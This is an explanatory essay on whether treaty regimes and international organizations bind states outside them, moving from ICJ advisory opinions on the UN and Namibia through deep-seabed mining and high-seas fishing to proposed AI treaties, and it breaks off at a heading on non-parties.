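Treaties can create organizations as well as rules for places. An organization, such as the commission that manages Antarctic marine life, will eventually deal with a state that never joined it. The organization may want to rent a building there or demand compensation for damage. The state can reply that the organization is a private arrangement among its members and has no standing to ask outsiders for anything.

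Waldock's draft article left out treaties that create organizations. Defenders of objective regimes still cite these treaties, relying mostly on three advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body. According to the United Nations record of the General Assembly legal committee's debate on the 1949 opinion, a delegate pointed out that an advisory opinion carries great weight but does not bind states as a judgment does.

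### The murder of Count Bernadotte

On 17 September 1948 gunmen from Lehi, a Zionist underground group, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat and the United Nations mediator in Palestine. They shot him in a part of Jerusalem that Israel controlled. Israel had declared independence in May and was not yet a UN member.

In December the General Assembly asked the Court, without naming Israel, whether the United Nations could bring an international claim against a state responsible for harm to one of its agents. It asked separately about the organization's own losses and about the harm to the victim and his family. Traditionally the victim's own state, here Sweden, brings such a claim.

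In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges of the International Court of Justice first considered whether the United Nations had international personality. By this they meant only that the organization could rely on duties its members owed it. The Charter does not settle the point, so the judges inferred personality from what the members had set up, including permanent organs, special tasks and a duty on every member to assist. They added that the organization could not do its work if each claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices".

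They reasoned similarly about harm to the victim. A mediator who had to rely on his own government for protection would be less independent of it, so the organization's power to protect him followed from the work its members had given it.

This reasoning is persuasive against a member because it follows from what the members had already agreed to, but it does not apply to a state that had agreed to nothing. In one sentence about outsiders, the judges added that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality, and not merely personality recognized by them alone".

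The judges cited no article or precedent for this. Article 104 of the Charter gives the United Nations legal capacity only in the territory of its members. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a journal comment from the time, noted that the Court had gone further by allowing claims against any responsible government.

All fifteen judges agreed that the United Nations could claim for its own losses, even from a non-member. By eleven votes to four, they held that it could also claim for harm to the victim, whether or not the responsible state was a member.

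The opinion affected non-member states less than the phrase "objective international personality" suggests. The judges described the capacity to bring a claim as the capacity to protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate and request a hearing before a tribunal. A state could still refuse to go before the tribunal. The judges also assumed that the state had broken a duty, and declined to discuss how a non-member might have come to owe one.

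Israel joined the United Nations on 11 May 1949, a month after the opinion, and in 1950 it paid the $54,628 that the organization had claimed. Because Israel was already a member when it paid, the payment does not show what an outsider would have owed.

### Why would fifty states be enough?

Schweisfurth complains that the judges gave no reason beyond the number of states that had created the organization. He also repeats Cahier's point that states have no duty to recognize each other, so it would be odd if they had to recognize an organization that other states had created.

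The number is also awkward because much of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule in 1945. The fifty states that drew up the Charter at San Francisco that year were a vast majority of independent states, but only four of them were African. Pal and Tabibi made a similar complaint about older regimes when the ILC debated Waldock's article.

Schweisfurth's evidence from practice is weaker. He points out that many socialist states did not recognize the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Soviet bloc's trade organization, Comecon, established official relations with the Community only in 1988, three decades after the Community was founded. This is good evidence that states have no general duty to recognize organizations. But a defender of the 1949 opinion can accept the example and reply that the Community was too small. It had six members at first and ten when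 Schweisfurth wrote, far from the vast majority of states the judges had in mind.

That defence makes it more obvious that the judges did not explain why fifty states can create an objective personality if ten cannot. Custom could explain the difference. When nearly every government signs agreements with the United Nations, receives its envoys and answers its letters, the practice of treating it as a legal person becomes general. That practice is overwhelming now, but it was much more limited in April 1949, less than four years after the Charter came into force.

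### Existence and obedience

The best reply to the critics is in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949). Krylov thought that non-members could not fail to recognize the existence of the United Nations "as an objective fact", but that they would need to make a special agreement with it to owe it a legal obligation. Krylov, a Soviet judge, was one of the four who denied that the organization could claim for harm to its agents. He thought that states should create such a right by convention and that the Court had no power to invent it.

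A state can recognise that an institution exists in law without accepting the obligations of membership, as Switzerland did with the United Nations before joining in 2002. The UN took over the old League of Nations buildings in Geneva, and in 1946 the Swiss government made an agreement with it that recognised its international personality and gave it immunity from Swiss courts. The agreement gave Switzerland some duties as host but did not commit it to carrying out the Security Council's decisions.

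Someone who deals with a foreign company is in much the same position. She cannot refuse to pay its invoice on the ground that she never consented to its founding, but the company's internal rules do not bind her.

The distinction also answers much of Cahier's puzzle. A government may refuse for decades to recognize a neighbouring state, in the sense of sending no ambassador and signing no treaties, but it is still not free to bomb that state's cities. Similarly, an outsider can decline all relations with the United Nations, but that does not entitle it to attack a UN mediator.

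Recognizing that an organization exists places some legal burden on a non-member. Krylov joined the unanimous vote that the organization could claim for its own losses, which he thought could include medical and funeral expenses. A claim for those expenses must rest on some duty that the non-member has broken, but the duty need not come from the Charter. If a state's soldiers burn an aeroplane, general law may require the state to compensate the owner, and once the United Nations exists in law, it can be the owner. As with a cession, only the beneficiary of the duty changes.

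The objective personality of the United Nations explains why it could bring a claim against Israel, but not why Israel owed Bernadotte protection. The majority derived the power to protect agents largely from promises the members had made, above all the promise to give the organization "every assistance", and Israel was not yet a member. If Israel had a duty in September 1948 to keep Bernadotte safe, it probably came from having received him as a mediator, or from the general law on envoys.

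### A mandate that outlived the League

The League of Nations raised a different question when it dissolved in April 1946. Germany had given up its colony of South West Africa, now Namibia, after the First World War. In 1920 the League had given South Africa a mandate to govern the territory for the benefit of its inhabitants and report to the League each year. South Africa, which wanted to annex the territory, argued that a mandate is a contract between an agent and a principal, and that the contract ended when the principal ceased to exist.

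In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the International Court of Justice unanimously held that the mandate was still in force. It rejected the comparison with a private contract because the mandate had created an international status for the territory, in the interest of its people and of humanity in general. South Africa's duties to those people, such as the ban on forced labour, made sense even without the League of Nations. South Africa's authority over the territory also came from the mandate, so it could not keep that authority while claiming that the mandate and its duties had lapsed.

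South Africa had accepted the mandate and belonged to the League, so it was not an outsider. The judges noted that all the League's members had recognized the territory's status. In 1946 and 1947 South Africa had also repeatedly told the League and the United Nations that its obligations continued. Although some of what the judges said resembles the Åland jurists' view of objective law, anyone who believes that states are bound only by consent could have reached the same result.

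McNair (1950) stated the doctrine of objective regimes openly in *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair*, where he set out the semi-legislative theory and relied on Åland and the Kiel Canal. He thought the mandates were an even stronger case than Åland, since thirty states had signed the peace treaties that created them and the public interest reached far beyond Europe. The mandate was also partly dispositive, so the rights it created could outlast the League.

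McNair held that South Africa's rights in the territory were valid against the whole world, "or at any rate" against every state that had belonged to the League or had otherwise recognized the mandate. That qualification concedes most of the disputed point, because a state that has recognized a status has in some sense consented to it.

McNair also disagreed with the majority about supervision. By twelve votes to two, the judges held that South Africa now had to report to the UN General Assembly. They reasoned that supervision was still needed after the League ended and that the Assembly did similar work. McNair replied that nobody had transferred the League's powers to the United Nations and that South Africa had not agreed to the change. He said that imposing a new supervisor would be "a piece of judicial legislation". Even the leading judicial supporter of objective regimes thus thought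 that the territory's status could survive by itself, but that a new institution needed South Africa's consent to supervise the country.

### Namibia and the states outside the United Nations

McNair had said that any former League member could take South Africa to court over the mandate, and Ethiopia and Liberia brought such a case. In 1966 the judges divided seven to seven, and the president's casting vote defeated the case on the ground that the two states had no legal interest of their own. Three months later the General Assembly declared the mandate over. South Africa stayed in the territory, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence there illegal and called on all states to avoid dealings that implied it was legal.

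The Security Council then asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence in Namibia had for states. In *Namibia (S.W. Africa)* (1971), the Court held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to leave, and by eleven to four that UN members had to treat its presence as illegal. Members could not keep consuls in Namibia, do business that entrenched South African rule there, or make treaties with South Africa that claimed to cover the territory. They could still accept South Africa's records of births, deaths and marriages there, since ignoring those would hurt only the inhabitants.

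Switzerland and both German states were then outside the United Nations. The judges said that the Charter's articles on the Security Council's powers did not bind such states, but that the illegality of South Africa's presence was still opposable to them, "in the sense of barring *erga omnes* the legality" of the situation. For example, a state that had relations with South Africa over Namibia could not expect UN members to recognize the results.

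Suppose that in 1972 a Swiss company had bought a mining concession from the South African administration in Namibia. Other countries could have treated the concession as worthless and let someone else claim the ore, and Switzerland could not have complained that this ignored its rights. So far the judges had put Switzerland under no duty and had only told it that the seller had no title. The rule that a seller without title cannot pass one on does not depend on a theory of objective regimes, which helps explain why Cahier thought the notion unnecessary in this case.

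But the judges also said it was "for non-member States to act in accordance with those decisions", and their formal answer said it was "incumbent" on those states to assist the United Nations. This sounds like a duty, but if it was one, its source is unclear, since the judges had just ruled out the Charter. The most likely source is general international law. In 2001 the ILC wrote that no state may recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic rules of international law, or help to maintain it. South Africa's denial of self-determination to the Namibians was probably such a breach. On that view, Switzerland's duty arose from South Africa's conduct, and the UN resolutions officially established the breach.

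### Article 2(6) of the Charter

Under Article 2(6) of the Charter, the United Nations "shall ensure" that non-members act in accordance with its principles so far as is necessary for peace and security. Like Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, this article puts the duty on insiders, and Schweisfurth concludes that it binds only the organization.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, disagreed in *The Law of the United Nations* (1950). He reasoned that the UN can ensure good behaviour only if it may act against a state that misbehaves, and he held that a rule backed by a sanction is a legal duty. He admitted that trying to bind states that had not signed the Charter was revolutionary under existing law.

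The two readings differ less in practice than one might expect. Ronald St. J. Macdonald, a Canadian lawyer, separates the Charter's general principles, which states now largely accept as valid for all states (erga omnes), from the more technical provisions that set up the organization. The ban on aggression is one of the general principles and binds non-members as customary law. North Korea was not a member when it invaded the South in 1950, but it could hardly claim a right to invade, and the Security Council did not need Article 2(6) to say so. The technical provisions, including the duty to obey the Council, bind only members.

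In December 1966 the UN Security Council ordered trade sanctions against Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. It urged non-member states to join in, referring to Article 2 of the UN Charter. Switzerland, then a non-member, replied that as a neutral state it could not submit to mandatory UN sanctions. It had nevertheless restricted imports from Rhodesia, independently and without recognizing any legal obligation, so that traders could not use Swiss territory to evade the sanctions.

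Switzerland complied in part but denied at the time that it had to, which is much clearer evidence than other outsiders' silence about Antarctica or Åland. The United Nations had more than 120 members by then, up from fifty in 1945, but the Swiss still did not accept that the Council could give them orders.

### Can the Security Council impose a regime?

The position is much simpler for members, who agree in Article 25 to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Namibia judges held that this duty covers more than sanctions and military measures, and that it binds even members who voted against a decision or had no seat on the Council.

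A UN Security Council decision can bind a member to terms it detests, but it is still not an objective regime, because the member consented to the Council's power when it joined. This consent to unknown future orders is arguably close to the consent "in blank" that makes Schweisfurth's theory so elastic, but it does not have to be assumed, because members promised it in writing in Article 25 of the UN Charter. That promise now covers 193 members, nearly every state.

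The wording of the resolution matters. In 1971 some argued that the Council had only urged states to act, since it had used the words "calls upon". The judges said that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the debate behind it, the Charter articles it invokes and the surrounding circumstances. They found the Namibia resolutions binding partly because the Council had expressly recalled Article 25 in 1969. If the Council merely welcomed the treaty on the demilitarized strait, Outsider B could carry on as before.

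There is also some doubt about whether the Council's responsibility for peace includes deciding who owns a territory or what its status should be. The question came up early over Trieste, which the 1947 peace treaty with Italy was to make a free territory under the Council's protection. Australia abstained because it doubted that the Charter allowed this. The Secretary-General advised that members had given the Council powers to match its responsibility for peace, limited only by the Charter's purposes and principles. The judges in the Namibia case later quoted that advice with approval. Trieste did little to settle the question, because the Council never managed to appoint a governor.

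Subedi's argument for settlements imposed by the United Nations starts from this kind of power. His proviso that the resolutions must have the elements of an objective regime seems unnecessary for UN members, because a valid decision under Article 25 binds them anyway. Objective-regime status would matter for a non-member, or if the settlement were supposed to last after the Council had withdrawn its order. Article 25 does not help in either case, so Subedi's proposal would have to rely on the doctrine of objective regimes where it has the least support.

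The Council came closest to imposing a settlement after the Gulf War of 1991. In Resolution 687 it demanded that Iraq and Kuwait respect a boundary they had agreed in 1963, arranged for experts to mark it on the ground, and created a demilitarized zone reaching ten kilometres into Iraq and five into Kuwait. Even then the Council made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of the resolution. Iraq accepted under protest, and in 1994 it recognized the boundary separately. The boundary remains, but the Council abolished the demilitarized zone in 2003 with another resolution.

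## What happens when outsiders mine or fish under their own rules?

The Security Council has given no orders about mining the deep seabed or fishing on the high seas, and no state owns either place. A treaty about them therefore cannot rely on a UN member's duty to obey the Council or on a territorial owner's power to refuse entry. Some outsiders also want the metals or tuna, which they can sell, and have the ships to collect them, whereas hardly any ever wanted to build a fort on Åland.

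### The common heritage of mankind

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives coastal states rights over the seabed near their shores. Part XI covers the seabed farther out, which the Convention calls the Area. Under Article 136, the Area and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind. Malaysia wanted to extend this principle to Antarctica.

Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty or sovereign rights over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Anyone acquiring minerals must do so under Part XI, and states may not recognize rights acquired any other way.

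To explore, a company needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a state that has joined the Convention. The contract normally runs for fifteen years. Most of the interest is in nodules, metal-rich lumps that lie loose on parts of the Pacific floor. An applicant for nodules usually has to propose an area big enough for two mines and give up half of it, which the Authority reserves for its own future mining arm or for developing countries. Mining requires a separate contract, and the Authority has not finished writing the rules for mining contracts. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), the Authority has 171 member states plus the European Union, and negotiations on the rules will continue into 2027.

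The United States voted against the Convention in 1982 because of Part XI and has never joined. A state could be bound by Part XI's ban on owning the seabed without being bound by its requirement to get a contract from the Authority, but people debating whether Part XI binds the United States often treat the two rules as one.

### Does Part XI bind the United States?

Those who think Part XI binds everyone can point out that the drafters wrote "No State" in Article 137, not "No State Party". That wording cannot overcome the pacta tertiis rule by itself, but they have better evidence in the history. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and already contained the ban on sovereignty and appropriation. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favor. Since then, nearly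 every state has joined the Convention, and nearly everyone who wanted to explore the Area has gone to the Authority.

The declaration also said that an international regime, still to be established, would govern the exploitation of the seabed. Such declarations are not binding in themselves, and voting for a system that states have yet to negotiate does not mean accepting its eventual terms. The contrary view is that the United States accepted the licensing system in advance by voting for the declaration.

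The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, and that a treaty cannot take this freedom away from a state that rejected it. Congress wrote this view into the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which it meant as an interim measure until a treaty came into force for the United States. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies, but it disclaims any US sovereignty over the deep seabed or ownership of it. A licence excludes other Americans and nationals of states that have a reciprocal arrangement with the United States, but not companies from other states, such as China.

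In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called seabed mining "a lawful exercise of the freedom of the high seas open to all nations". NOAA issued its first exploration licences the following year.

On this evidence, the ban on claiming sovereignty almost certainly binds the United States. It voted for the ban in 1970, repeated it in its own law and has never opposed it. That should be enough even under Schweisfurth's strict view of custom.

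The licensing system differs because the United States is a real Outsider B. It objected, and gave its reasons, before the Convention came into force. If licensing has become custom, the United States has a strong claim to be a persistent objector. Klein's theory does not help the Authority either, because the United States protested and, as in Antarctica's unclaimed sector, there is no territorial sovereign to take part. Whether Fitzmaurice's duty of respect applies depends on whether mining was already a freedom of the high seas. That is hard to prove either way, because nobody was mining the deep seabed in 1958, when states listed the main freedoms in an earlier convention and left the list open. McNair's theory of general acceptance is therefore the most promising one for the Authority, though it has the weakness that the ILC's members saw in it.

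The American objection also has weak points. In 1994 states adopted an agreement on Part XI, largely to meet the complaints of industrial countries. The United States helped to negotiate it, signed it and took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998, though the Senate never approved membership. A court might ask whether this interrupted the American record of objection. It probably did not, since a state that negotiates over the terms of joining is acting as though it has not yet joined. The Belgian lawyer Franckx, in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement*, writes that the 1994 agreement radically changed the substance of Part XI, and that some adjustment was necessary for states to accept the Convention generally. The Convention's supporters would have had less reason to concede so much if Part XI had already bound the states that were holding out.

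The comparison with fishing causes more trouble for the American view. After a trawler leaves, others can fish the same water. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so a company that clears a field has used it up, and it needs the field to itself while it works. A permit to do that might amount to appropriation, which the ban covers. The United States can consistently answer that its permits do not keep foreigners out, but such permits give their holders very little protection against foreign rivals.

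### The 2025 order and the applications

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on offshore minerals, directing the Secretary of Commerce to speed up exploration licences and commercial recovery permits under the 1980 act, including for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. He also asked for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits of such mining was feasible, an idea that draws partly on the common heritage principle.

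The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary, and other companies followed. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that by October 2026, companies had applied for or received American rights to large parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. Together, these parts were about half the size of the area the international community had designated for mining. Some of the claims overlap with the Authority's contracts, others with the areas it reserves for developing countries, and some with each other.

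The overlaps create a legal problem even on the American view of the law. A state that uses a freedom of the high seas must show reasonable regard for other states' use of it, and the 1980 act includes this limit. If an American company mined a block that a Japanese or German contractor had spent years surveying, it would be hard to argue that the United States had shown reasonable regard, whether or not the Authority's contract bound it.

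NOAA has moved more slowly than the applicants would like. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced in June that its application was in "substantial compliance". NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls this the first such certification since Trump took office. The centre and a Hawaiian conservation group sued over the certification on 30 September, but they relied on American rules about public participation, so the court may never consider the law of the sea.

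On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on its exploration licence and commercial recovery permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). As of October, nobody had begun commercial mining on the deep seabed, and no company had asked the Authority for permission to start.

The American leases that Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) reported in November cover seabed off American Samoa. The United States has a coastal state's rights there, so the leases are not part of this dispute.

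### What can the Authority do?

China's foreign ministry said the day after the order that it violated international law. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has taken the same position, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. In June 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a UN ocean conference that the deep seabed was not for sale. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026) reports that the Authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive mandate over mining in the Area when they met in July 2026.

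This is good evidence of what members think the law is. But as with equidistance in the North Sea, the parties' support does not show what obligations an outsider has, and later unanimity does not cancel an early objection.

The Authority has more power over companies that hold its contracts. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company have exploration contracts with the Authority: Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining, sponsored by Tonga. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still meeting its obligations under those contracts. The subsidiaries sued the Authority in June 2026, arguing that the inquiry was unfair, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). They filed the case in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law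 of the Sea. Antsygina (2026) notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the Chamber had never before heard contentious cases under Part XI.

On 18 July 2026 the Chamber made its first orders. It let the inquiry continue but set safeguards for how the Authority must conduct it (Hong 2026, *Before Exploitation Begins*). In the Nauru company's case, the judges unanimously told the Authority to follow its own legal framework, including due process, both in the inquiry and in deciding whether to extend the company's contract (Transnational Dispute Management 2026, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*).

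The Authority's Council then extended the contract. Greenpeace called the decision a dangerous precedent. It also said the subsidiary would make payments to Nauru's government if the American sister company mined without the Authority's permission. If so, Nauru, a member of the Authority, stands to profit from mining outside the system it has promised to uphold. But the extension does not mean the Council accepted the American permits. Many members regarded the inquiry and the extension as separate procedures, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A field of manganese nodules* (2026), and refusing the extension as a punishment before the inquiry had finished would have been hard to reconcile with the Chamber's order.

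The Authority has much less power over a company that holds no contract with it. The United States cannot be a defendant before the Chamber, which hears disputes among the Convention's parties, the Authority and its contractors. Members discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. An opinion could clarify what members must do, but it would not bind the United States.

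Article 137 of the Convention bars parties from recognizing rights in minerals that anyone acquires outside Part XI. Suppose an American company ships nodules to a refinery in Japan, which is a party. Japan can keep the cargo out without proving that the United States broke the law, though it may have to justify the ban under trade rules. It would need a stronger argument to confiscate the cargo, because the company owns the nodules if mining is still a freedom of the high seas. By contrast, a buyer of a Namibian concession in 1972 got nothing, because South Africa had no right to be in Namibia.

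The United States comes closer than any earlier outsider to providing a case that could distinguish between the theories. It objected early, and it now has companies ready to act on the objection. The case is incomplete because nobody has held the United States to the licensing system, and no international court has obvious jurisdiction to do so. If the first permits go ahead, the regime will continue among its members, but it will be hard to argue that it governs the whole seabed. The ban on claiming sovereignty over the seabed faces no similar challenge, perhaps because the United States has never wanted to make such a claim.

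### Who may fish on the high seas?

Members of the Authority could not stop an American mining ship at sea merely because it lacked the Authority's permission. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies can normally stop it. The few exceptions, such as piracy and the slave trade, do not cover mining or fishing without permission. Fisheries officials have faced this problem for much longer than the Authority has.

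A coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Many valuable fish cross that line, including some stocks of cod and pollock that straddle it and tuna that travel across whole oceans. States have set up regional organizations to agree on catch limits for these fish, but a boat from a state outside the organization could ignore the limits and benefit from everyone else's restraint. An owner who disliked a quota could also re-register the boat in a non-member state.

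In 1995 a UN conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement to close this gap. Under Article 8(4), only states that belong to the regional organization, or that agree to apply its rules, "shall have access" to the fish those rules cover. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must not authorize its ships to catch those fish.

The Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña argued in 1999 that the Agreement could be identified with an objective regime, one that governs outsiders as well as parties. In his view, it only set conditions on the right to fish and did not take that right away from anyone, because the right had never included fishing without regulation.

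Rayfuse (1999), in *The United Nations Agreement on Straddling and Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, rejected the claim that the Agreement created an objective regime, though some points supported it. More than 105 states took part in the conference, so the Agreement was not a great-power bargain. Conserving fish is plausibly in the general interest. The drafters also mostly wrote "states" rather than "states parties", and they extended the rules to "fishing entities", a phrase meant for Taiwan, which has a huge fleet but had no way to become a party.

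But Japan also noticed the wording, and near the end of the negotiations it asked whether the word "state" in the articles on enforcement might affect countries that did not join. The chairman, Satya Nandan of Fiji, replied that the conference understood those articles to apply only to parties. Waldock's draft and Klein's theory both require the parties to intend a general effect, so this answer seriously weakens the claim, at least for enforcement.

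Rayfuse adds that several states objected strongly to parts of the text, and that newcomers to a fishery would find it hard to get a share. A state that had never fished a stock might reasonably ask whose interest the rules served. Waldock's category had also never included the high seas.

Franckx reached the same conclusion by going through the Agreement's articles. He considered Article 8(4) too new to count as existing law, so it could bind only parties. The boarding article, which seems to depart most from the old rules, also applies only to parties. It lets inspectors from one state board ships of "another State Party to this Agreement" on the high seas, even if the ship's state does not belong to the regional organization, but that state accepted boarding when it joined the Agreement. Franckx even advised governments that had difficulty with the Agreement to consider staying out, which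 makes sense only if it would not bind them as non-parties.

Writing in 2000, Franckx also doubted that the Agreement's rules could become custom later, because custom is badly suited to detailed technical rules. That is convincing for boarding procedures and licence records, but less so for Article 8(4), which is about as simple as the ban on bases in Antarctica. The Agreement came into force in 2001 and now has more than ninety parties, so custom may have moved towards Article 8(4). However, Rayfuse found that non-members had gone on fishing in nearly all the regulated areas after 1995, and an access rule cannot easily become custom while the states it is meant to exclude keep fishing.

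Outsiders still cannot fish as they please, because the 1982 Convention and, according to Rayfuse, custom require states to cooperate in conserving high-seas fish. An outsider that refuses even to discuss limits may be breaking that duty. Under the older law, though, a state that cooperated badly did not lose access to the fish. The Agreement made access depend on cooperation, but an outsider has not accepted that change.

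### Which powers do the parties have over an outsider's boat?

Franckx's reading allows a fairly exact list of the powers. The table compares two boats whose home states have both stayed out of the regional organization. Only the first boat's state has joined the 1995 Agreement.

| What another state might do | State has joined the Agreement | State has joined neither |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the boat and report it to its government | Yes | Yes |
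| Board and inspect it on the high seas | Yes, if the inspecting state belongs to the regional organization | No, unless its flag state agrees |
| Take it to port over a serious violation | Yes, under the Agreement's procedure | No, unless its flag state agrees |
| Inspect its papers, gear and catch once it enters port voluntarily | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse to let it land its catch | Yes | Yes |
| Punish the owner for fishing on the high seas | Only if the flag state authorizes it | Only if the flag state authorizes it |

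Nearly all the powers that work against a complete outsider apply in port, and they come from a state's control over its own harbours rather than from the Agreement. A state can set conditions for foreign ships that want to use its harbours, as long as it does not discriminate among them. Article 33 of the Agreement requires parties to deter outsiders' boats from undermining it, but only by measures consistent with international law. This duty, like the one in Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, binds only the parties.

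Regional organizations have relied heavily on these powers. In 1997 the organization for the northwest Atlantic adopted a scheme under which members inspect an outsider's boat before it can land fish. The Atlantic tuna commission was the first to use trade sanctions, which raise harder questions about discrimination. Since 2016 a separate treaty has required its parties to deny the use of their ports to boats that have fished illegally.

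Newer treaties still rely on persuading outsiders. The High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026, lets its parties create protected areas in waters that no state owns. They promise to encourage other states to join the treaty and adopt laws consistent with it.

#### Two disputes over outsiders

Rayfuse gives one example of an outsider backing down. In February 1998 Australia and New Zealand agreed to stop catching orange roughy on the high seas above the South Tasman Rise, an undersea ridge south of Tasmania. On 1 July 1999, during the spawning season, an Australian air force plane spotted two South African trawlers fishing for the species there, about four nautical miles outside Australia's zone. Australia protested that the two governments already managed the stock and that no other state could let its boats fish for it. After tense diplomacy, South Africa changed the boats'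 licences and they left.

South Africa acted in line with a rule that two other states had made for the high seas, but it did not say that the law required it to withdraw. None of the three had yet ratified the 1995 Agreement, so South Africa did not owe compliance under it. South Africa had toothfish that crossed the edge of its own zone, so it stood to gain if other countries respected arrangements of this kind. It may also have hoped to negotiate a share of the roughy. Rayfuse calls the precedent promising but ambiguous, which seems right.

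The tribunal that later heard the seabed cases was more cautious about outsiders. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, Australia and New Zealand were in dispute with Japan over catches of a stock the three managed together. The judges noticed that non-members were catching much more of it than before. They told the three states to try further to reach agreement with the non-members, and Franckx points out that no judge suggested the three could exclude them. This is only modest evidence against Article 8(4), because the Agreement was not yet in force and none of the outsiders was before the tribunal.

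#### Outsiders with their own ports

Port controls are most effective against a boat that has to sell its fish in a member's market. A small state that mainly registers foreign boats for a fee can lose its customers quickly once the main fishing ports close to them. China would be much harder to pressure this way, since it has a huge distant-water fleet and its own harbours and buyers. It signed the 1995 Agreement in 1996 but did not ratify it for decades. But it has joined many of the regional organizations and accepted many of their catch limits, so nobody has had to find out whether Article 8(4) could legally exclude it without its consent.

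The United States also has a large home market for metals, so a refusal by other countries to buy American nodules would hurt less than a closed port hurts a small fishing company. But it belongs to the fisheries regime, having ratified the 1995 Agreement in 1996, although it has never joined the Convention that the Agreement implements. Inspectors from other parties may therefore board an American trawler on the high seas in a regulated fishery. No member of the Authority may board an American mining ship for working without a contract, because the United States has never joined a treaty that limits its freedom to mine the seabed.

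## Could an AI treaty claim effect against states outside it?

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which stand on some state's territory. A state outside an AI treaty could therefore do everything the treaty forbids within its own borders. Its legal position is stronger than that of a state that mines the deep seabed or fishes the high seas under its own rules, because those areas lie outside any state's territory.

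### What exists in late 2026

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first binding treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By the end of June, the Dutch government's log, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, listed only one ratification, from the European Union, which is not a member state.

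The AI convention claims no authority over states outside it. Its duties fall on "each Party", and Article 25 merely encourages the parties to help other states act consistently with the convention and join it. The Antarctic Treaty goes further by requiring its parties to make an effort to stop anyone from acting against it. A state that did not help write the AI convention can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

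Even if the convention bound every state, it would do little to restrict the training of powerful models. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. There is no text yet. The G20 normally issues political declarations, so the compact may not be a treaty. A declaration could still help a customary rule form, as the UN's 1970 declaration on the seabed did.

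Private researchers have drafted much stricter treaties. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of computing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would kill everyone if built with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, proposed a similar halt under American and Chinese leadership in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

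All three drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and set the initial limit at 10^24 FLOP. The most advanced models already exceeded that limit in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times as much.

The two later drafts also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the drafters can leave smaller groups unmonitored.

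### What the drafts do about non-parties

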